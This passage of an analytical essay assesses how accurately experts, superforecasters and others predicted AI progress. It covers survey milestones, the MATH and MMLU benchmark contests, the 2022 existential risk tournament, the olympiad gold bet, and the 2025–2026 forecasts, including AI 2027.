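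Levermore saw some reason to trust the experts' overall sense of pace, since none of his rescaled forecasts scored better. But his rounding down exaggerates the differences. For example, multiplying the waits by 1.2 moves the median for sorting lists from 5 years to 6, so the forecast probability at five and a half years drops from 50 to 10 percent. The table's last column instead uses straight lines between the three dates for each task, and keeps the probability at 90 percent after the last date.

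| Waiting times | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both) | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| as forecast | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The rounding barely changed the experts' own score and mainly made the alternatives look worse. With straight lines, any pace factor between about 0.8 and 1.2 fits the record equally well, and only the largest changes to the pace fit noticeably worse. The experts' pace was roughly right over the whole list, but we can't conclude more than that from the data.

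There is only weak evidence that respondents knew which tasks would come first, because about one in nine possible shuffles of the dates scores at least as well as the real forecast. Levermore's single shuffle scored 0.31, which is worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles.

One reason is that the median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, so it could not distinguish the six of those that had happened by February 2023 from the nine that had not. The medians also come from few people. Grace and colleagues asked between 24 and 52 respondents about each task, and only about half of them named dates, so the StarCraft median comes from roughly a dozen answers.

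### Early text and late games

The total was right because two errors cancelled out. The table compares the number of tasks respondents expected AI to have achieved by the time Levermore scored them with the number he judged it had achieved. The expected numbers again use straight lines.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | 11 | 3.1 | 6 |
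| Images and sound | 8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Maths and physics | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

AI achieved nearly twice as many language and coding milestones as respondents had expected. In games and robotics combined, they expected it to achieve about four, but it achieved only one, winning at poker. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, described the same pattern in 2023.

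The milestones provide little evidence about robotics, because only three needed a robot and only one of those, laundry, was past its median date in February 2023. The other two, the race and the LEGO set, hadn't been achieved either, but they weren't expected until 2026. Most of the late milestones were in games, where the delays may reflect what laboratories chose to work on more than what they could do.

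Angry Birds is the clearest missed forecast. Respondents who named dates gave the task a 90 percent chance of being feasible within six years, and it is the only forecast at that confidence level that Alexander found to be wrong. The game seems well suited to existing methods because its controls are simple and every shot gets a score. In the discussion under Alexander's post, Levermore said the forecast probably failed mainly because no laboratory had seriously tried the task.

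This is a problem for his method, because the survey asked what was feasible and he could count only published results. He gave a rough 40 to 50 percent chance that two of four tasks would have been achieved if they had been attempted a year earlier: Angry Birds, fast Atari learning, laundry and Go with limited practice. Two more successes in games would close most of the gap between respondents' forecasts for games and the results. The problem doesn't affect the finding that text and code milestones arrived early, because those systems existed and people could test them.

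### Disputed verdicts

The published score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when Levermore changed two verdicts after comments from Alexander. One was StarCraft, which he had counted as achieved, but DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8 percent of human players without reliably beating the very best. This change did not affect the score because he had put the forecast at 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

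The whole increase came from the other change, which was about explaining a machine's moves in a game, and the evidence for it was weak. Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. He then asked it to imagine watching a different program play an old video game and describe what that program was doing. But the task was to explain the machine's actual choice of moves, for any game that a machine can play well, and a fluent account of an imagined game doesn't show that ChatGPT could do this.

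Readers questioned several other verdicts:

- **Python code.** The survey said to suppose that the system was given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models learn from public code, which already contains sorting programs. Levermore replied that the restriction applied to what the system has in front of it when it does the task, not to its training.
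- **Sorting lists.** Levermore's evidence was an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers faster than standard methods. The survey question was about whether a system could learn to sort without being told the form of the solution, which speed alone does not prove.
- **Transcription.** OpenAI reported that Whisper, its speech recognition system, came close to professional transcribers in English. However, the task specified a noisy setting and a variety of accents, and one reader who tried such a recording thought that a typical person would have done better.

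These disputes could change the score substantially. If 7 tasks were achieved, the bottom of Levermore's 90 percent range, the score could be as low as 0.14. If 15 were achieved, the top of the range, it could be as high as 0.34, which is worse than random probabilities would get on average. Both figures assume that the disputed tasks are ones he had at 10 percent, where a changed verdict affects the score most.

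### The position in 2026

By mid-2026, the median dates from the group of respondents who named dates had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. The ten-year period for which a second group gave probabilities had also ended. The first group's answers imply that about 18 of the tasks should have been feasible by then, and the second group's imply about 13. Levermore wrote in 2023 that he would probably update his scoring in a year, but he doesn't seem to have done so. The verdicts below are therefore new.

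The essay milestone is the easiest to settle. To meet it, an AI had to write an essay that would receive high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. The survey's example question was how whaling affected the industrial revolution. One reader of Levermore's post put that question to ChatGPT, and a history teacher gave the answer 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Levermore also wasn't persuaded by a report that a philosophy professor had called a ChatGPT essay the best in his class, because the student might have edited it.

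OpenAI released GPT-4 a few weeks later, in March 2023. Levermore thought it met the standard, though he hadn't looked into it closely, and Planned Obsolescence noted that it did well even in college classes. It seems fair to count the essay milestone as reached in 2023, almost exactly matching the seven-year median forecast. The respondents who gave probabilities had put the chance of reaching it by 2026 at only 25 percent.

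AI has probably reached the translation milestone too, perhaps a year or two after the median forecast of 2023. It only has to translate as well as a fluent amateur, but for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Opinions were divided in early 2023. After a few quick tests, Alexander thought ChatGPT met the standard, although his published table still marked the task as open. An Italian speaker found machine translation usually better than his own, except with idioms, while three bilingual friends of Levermore's all thought they could do better. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

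The forecast for the Putnam competition is the most striking error on the list. Respondents who named dates gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants by 2051, and the others gave it a 5 percent chance by 2026. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so a leading laboratory's model could very probably match the best Putnam entrants. If so, the median forecast of 2051 was about 25 years too late.

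The physical tasks are harder to assess. In 2023, Levermore and Alexander both judged that no robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, or beat the fastest runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. That may have changed in the three years since, so both are best left open. A robot that folds neatly but slowly wouldn't count, nor would one that finishes behind the leading runners.

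The top-forty song milestone is unresolved for a different reason. The task was to compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and a song's chart position also depends on who promotes and sings it. An AI-generated recording that reached the Top 40 would show that AI had met the milestone, but the lack of one wouldn't show that the music was too poor.

Adding the essay, translation and Putnam milestones to Levermore's ten brings the count to 13. Respondents who gave probabilities implied a total of 13, and those who named dates implied 18. The true count is probably higher, because this one includes no other progress after February 2023. Even so, it includes 8 of the 11 language and code tasks, while one group's forecasts implied 6 and the other's implied 4.

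The tasks that respondents were most confident about are a better test of whether they were overconfident. Respondents gave nine tasks at least a 90 percent chance of being feasible by mid-2026, so if their forecasts were well calibrated, about one of the nine should still be infeasible. AI had achieved four by February 2023. The other five were telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games quickly, and laundry. Unless most of these have become feasible since, respondents were overconfident, mainly about games and robots.

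### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same 32 tasks. Only about 6 percent of the respondents had taken part in 2016. By Alexander's count, AI had achieved nine of the tasks by 2023, all before the new survey's median dates. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon.

ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and judges decided that it met five of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. Because one product caused all five errors, they are not quite as bad as five separate mistakes. But respondents also predicted the order poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. Respondents again expected Angry Birds to come first.

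He suspects that many respondents don't work out a date but choose a wait that sounds right: about three years for something easy, five to ten for something of medium difficulty, and 50 for something hard. In 2016, such waits happened to be about right. Over the six years between the two surveys, the typical median date moved three years later, a slip rate of 0.5. Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks with the 2016 answers and found that researchers had moved 15 of them later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The release of ChatGPT had some effect. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier.

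Alexander's explanation fits the repeated ten-year answers in 2016, and it suggests that the accurate total was partly luck. It also fits the 2022 answers about tasks that AI had already achieved. For example, a program called Pluribus beat a group of poker professionals that included a World Series champion in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 was that AI would win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

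## Why did language models beat the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022?

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for dispute than forecasts of the survey milestones, because they predict a number. Forecasters predicted these scores in a 2021 contest and a larger 2022 tournament, and both times language models scored far higher than most of them expected.

The biggest surprises came on two tests, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school mathematicians, given without answer choices. Computer science students tested by its creators scored between 40 and 90 percent, according to Planned Obsolescence, while the best model in January 2021 scored about 7 percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering a wide range of academic and professional subjects. The language model GPT-3 scored 44 percent on it in 2020. Guessing scores about 25 percent,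 and specialists would score about 90 percent in their own subjects.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters had to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, assigning probabilities across the possible scores. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

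| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

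The forecasters made two large errors, both by underestimating progress on tests of language models. The video and image results fell within the range they had considered possible, and progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

Even on these benchmarks, the forecasters beat an assumption of no change, though only barely on MATH. Their error on MATH was 38 points, compared with 43 for assuming the 2021 score would stand, giving a skill score of 0.13. On MMLU they were off by about 11 points, less than half the error from assuming no change. Their overconfidence was a worse failure than the size of their errors. Planned Obsolescence notes that they thought a MATH score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely.

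The size of the forecasters' error on MATH depends partly on when the question closed. Google published the results of Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent, that same day. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But they hadn't expected a score above 50 percent until 2025, and that forecast would have been about three years too late even if Google had waited.

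Hypermind's software also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability, which may have made them look surer than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought this might explain why his range missed the MMLU result, but he was 90 percent sure that the MATH result would have beaten his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without the limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

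Machine learning researchers might not have done better, but hardly any of them had recorded a forecast. Steinhardt had found the contestants' MATH forecasts surprisingly high, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

### The second year

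In July 2022, already knowing Minerva's result, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result, 86.4 percent by OpenAI's GPT-4, was at his 66th percentile. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Metaculus forecasters did about equally well.

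Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time but again missed badly on MMLU. In mid-July, their median forecast for the following June's MMLU score was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2 percent. The forecasters therefore expected a lower score after a year of research than laboratories could probably have reached by combining published work.

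*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from the two years that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Two test results are weak support for that conclusion. There were almost no researchers' forecasts from the first year to compare with, and the best evidence for the second comes from one researcher whose group had built one of the tests. Still, it seems that someone who had taken the 2022 jump into account could forecast the next year's scores reasonably well.

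### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, provides a much larger sample. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants held discussions over four months and had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

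The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of the four main AI questions. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The last row covers AI's gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

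| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the four actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but neither group thought any of them more likely than not. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the outcomes were linked, because better language models helped with all of them, as with many of the survey milestones. If they were linked as closely as these figures allow, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts.

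The superforecasters' early caution came partly from not knowing about a recent result. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5 percent chance to a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50 percent. They raised their forecasts after several months of discussion, when the result was better known.

### The argument over olympiad gold

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, had argued about the same olympiad milestone. They were looking for a near-term event that their differing views of AI progress would lead them to forecast differently. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of AI reaching the gold standard at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at 8 percent. Yudkowsky had put it above 16 percent.

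Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano did, so if it happened, people who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it didn't, Christiano should gain only about 10 percent, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. Christiano later said it was reasonable to update less than this, since neither had thought very carefully about the question.

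Christiano had started with a lower figure. He raised it after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs, according to a comment of his quoted on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market page. He reasoned that an AI system would have four attempts, and that in some years several problems happen to suit computers. He was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem of each contest, giving it only a 4 percent chance of solving one in those four years.

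A former olympiad medallist, commenting on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, thought the gap between the two events should be even wider. In 2015, five of the six problems were of kinds that suit a specialised program. Such a program might have scored 35 of the 42 points without coming close to solving the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

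Almost exactly this happened ten years after that contest, except that the programs were language models. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which was again in combinatorics. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's, but he too had thought the medal unlikely, giving it a 16 percent chance.

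Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held, partly because he had worded it carefully. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system for writing formal proofs, solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. But Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count instead if it was in combinatorics and problem 6 was in algebra. Both were true in 2024, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. It also took several days, while human contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

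Even forecasts made shortly before the 2025 contest were partly wrong. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that studies AI trends, gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold if Google released its results. It gave a 60 percent chance that at least one general-purpose language model would solve three problems, for a bronze or silver medal, but only a 5 percent chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or produce a truly creative solution. Language models did solve problem 3, mainly because it was unusually easy for its place in the contest.

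### The other resolved questions

The superforecasters overestimated progress on two climate technologies in the tournament, so they did not always expect too little change. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

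The experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Specialists may be more optimistic about their own fields, in which case the AI experts' advantage was partly luck, because optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate in their field. Two fields are too few to tell whether the advantage came from optimism or knowledge.

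Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

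Individual participants didn't beat simple trend extrapolation, or even a rule that predicted no change. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

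Trend extrapolation can win across 38 questions and still fail on the few where something sudden happens, so its overall record doesn't show that it would have predicted the AI results. In 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend on MATH. The paper that introduced the test found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and warned that continuing that trend would not be enough.

The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Accuracy on short-run questions didn't settle the dispute, because it was almost uncorrelated with how worried participants were about each long-term risk.

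### Why the forecasts were too low

One likely cause is that forecasters underestimated how much companies would spend on training. More money buys more computing power to train larger models on more data, and such models tend to score better on broad tests like MMLU. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, and experts expected 6 to 20 percent. It also gives an outside estimate of 34 to 91 percent.

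Over the eight years to 2030, spending would slightly more than double at 11 percent annual growth, rise about 10-fold at 34 percent, and rise nearly 180-fold at 91 percent. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, while Planned Obsolescence predicted that one would pass $1 billion by 2025.

Teams that forecast low spending argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, and that companies were cutting costs. The experts initially forecast much higher spending, but discussion with the superforecasters led them to lower their estimates. On this question, at least, the discussion seems to have made the better-informed group's forecasts less accurate.

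Spending alone can't explain the MATH result, because Minerva's designers also changed how a model works on a problem. They gave a large language model extra training on technical text, had it write out its solutions step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. At the time of the 2021 contest, the published MATH scores came from models that neither wrote out steps nor took the most common answer from multiple attempts.

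Such methods can make scores jump because a moderate improvement in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves. As a rough example, suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model has to get every one right. A model that gets each step right 77 percent of the time solves about 7 percent of such problems, while one that gets each step right 93 percent of the time solves about 48 percent. Someone who watched only the final scores would see little warning of the jump.

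Forecasters may also have stayed too close to the most recent score, a habit that psychologists call anchoring. Hypermind showed the current scores next to the questions, and one participant in both competitions suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. Looking at earlier benchmarks might have helped. On LAMBADA, an older test in which models predict the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year of the test's publication, very close to the rise on MATH.

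It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Steinhardt tried to explain the 2023 gain on MATH, attributing it partly to GPT-4's size and training and partly to practice in writing solutions step by step. His forecast had been close to the actual score, but he admitted it had overlooked that larger models usually train on more data too.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate progress?

Even if these scores are accurate, they may overstate how much AI improved. MATH and MMLU are public, so a model trained on much of the internet may have seen the questions and answers. The contest rules barred training on the test questions, but accidental exposure is hard to rule out.

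The models can't have memorised the answers to the 2025 olympiad problems, because nobody had seen those problems when the laboratories built the models. They could still have learned from similar old problems, as human contestants do. Epoch AI also points out that a language model may have been trained on an obscure article containing the trick that a problem depends on. In an American contest that year, models identified a niche topic related to one problem but still didn't solve it.

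Leaks can't account for the whole rise, but laboratories also train models for particular tests. Minerva and the system that set the MATH record in 2023 both had extra training on technical text. GPT-4's MMLU score is better evidence of broad ability, because OpenAI gave the model five sample questions and no special training for the test. Targeted training doesn't excuse the forecasters, who had to predict the best score by *any* system and could have expected laboratories to train for a well-known test.

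The objection applies more strongly to AlphaProof, which writes only formal proofs and left geometry to a separate program. Epoch AI warned before the 2025 contest that even a gold for AlphaProof might show nothing new, since it could solve some hard problems by long, tedious case-checking. The models that reached gold that summer wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so their results are harder to dismiss as a special-purpose trick.

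Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes the best case that the medal depended on lucky problem selection. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which ranged from 5 to 50 for the 2025 problems.

| 2025 problem | Field | Difficulty | How the language models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics and geometry | 5 | solved it, with pages of algebra in place of a simple insight |
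| 2 | geometry | 20 | solved it by laborious calculation |
| 3 | number theory | 25 | solved it by the usual human route |
| 4 | number theory | 15 | solved it by the usual human route |
| 5 | algebra | 15 | solved it by the usual human route |
| 6 | combinatorics | 50 | did not find the answer |

An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single, extremely hard one. The other five were rated 25 or below, which has happened at only one other olympiad since 2000. Google had announced in May that a version of its Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 in the American contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five solved problems therefore required nothing that AI hadn't already done, and the remaining one was too hard to show a modest improvement. But Epoch AI credits the models with greater reliability, since each had only one attempt and produced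 five proofs without a logical gap.

This is a good argument about what happened between May and July 2025, but it does little to defend the forecasts made in 2022. If AI could already solve problems this difficult before the contest, it reached that level even earlier than the date of its medal. An easy paper also helps less than it might seem, because the cut-off for gold depends on how well the human contestants do. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, but in 2025 it took five.

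Luck mattered for a question with a deadline at the end of 2025. If that year's olympiad had included two hard problems, the models might well have missed gold, and forecasters who gave it a 2 percent chance would have looked right. But the delay would probably have lasted only a year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the next olympiad, in July 2026. Someone who had expected gold in 2035 would then have been off by nine years instead of ten.

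## Have forecasts made since 2023 been more accurate?

People who follow AI closely forecast 2025 benchmark scores much better than the 2021 contestants had forecast scores on MATH. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI developments, surveyed 421 people about what AI would be able to do by the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

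These people were not typical AI researchers. AI Digest recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, about three decades earlier than the date given in the 2016 survey.

The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks. The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 results, published in December 2024. The last column shows each forecast's skill score relative to an assumption of no change, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

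| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | Forecast | Result | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench | professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
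| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |

On the same measure, the 2021 contestants scored 0.13 on MATH, which is worse than every result here. However, the RE-Bench forecast may look more accurate than it was. The final RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

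The forecasts missed by the most points on Cybench, a hacking test. Many respondents thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on it because these would attract scrutiny. Others said the test looked hard, and they did not extend the existing trend.

Forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by only seven points, but they had expected almost twice the improvement that occurred. They argued that laboratories train heavily for this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 makes that explanation more likely. OpenAI found flawed tests in at least 59 percent of the 138 problems it checked, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84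 percent, which is below the forecast.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. So a year of benchmark results is weak evidence about which group is right about HLMI. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what those scores imply for replacing human workers.

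### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The low starting figure explains roughly two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

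By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50 percent each time would have scored, but three ratings from one company are a small sample. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

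Epoch AI says the forecast for weapons was low mainly because respondents underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training. The respondents were probably right that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, but a model could meet OpenAI's standard by doing either.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which scored the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members are more senior. Each month LEAP puts new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The panel is due to run until 2028, so the institute will be able to compare the forecasting records of people with different views.

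Most of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or 2040, so few can be scored yet. On the questions where recent results are relevant, the experts have underestimated AI progress.

The clearest case is LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After seeing results that included one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

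Similarly, only 23 percent of the experts and 6 percent of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, meaning that scores would be too high to separate the best models. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest part of the test. Unless the panel's criteria for saturation require more than this, most of the experts' forecasts were at least four years too late.

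The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel also forecast a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The measure, a model's 80 percent time horizon, is the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The panel expected the longest horizon of any model to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. By 8 May it was already 3.1 hours.

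The experts were still closer than the public. In the panel's first three rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons and more in 21 percent. That reverses the pattern in Walsh's earlier survey, though the questions were very different. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they tended to expect less progress.

In one exception, the institute described superforecasters as the group most optimistic about automated forecasting, with a median date of 2028 for AI to beat them. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that this summary differs greatly from the full report. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the dispute.

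### A vote share reported as a probability

A more serious objection was that the institute had misreported the panel's best-known result. It had announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) showed that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for what had happened.

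The share of a panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability that the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23 percent, although the first gives rapid progress no chance.

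Even a true probability that the rapid scenario would be the "best match" wouldn't be the probability that everything in it happens. A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, also raised the error with the institute and published a full explanation. The institute corrected its report and announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The figure is therefore not the panel's probability of very fast progress. The correction doesn't affect the benchmark forecasts.

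### Grading AI 2027

Other forecasters expected much more progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The scenario was a specific story, not quite a median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said its dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

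Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At 50 percent, events would take twice as long as predicted. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. It took six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

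The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep these from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

SWE-bench Verified was among the areas where progress was slowest relative to the scenario, which had scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was low largely because the graders had lowered their estimate of how useful AI already was in early 2025, so it reflects an error about the starting point more than about the pace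 of progress.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and used 75 percent for their own forecasts. The group had published no later grading by early October. A pace of 75 percent is a pace factor of 1.33, so what takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality.

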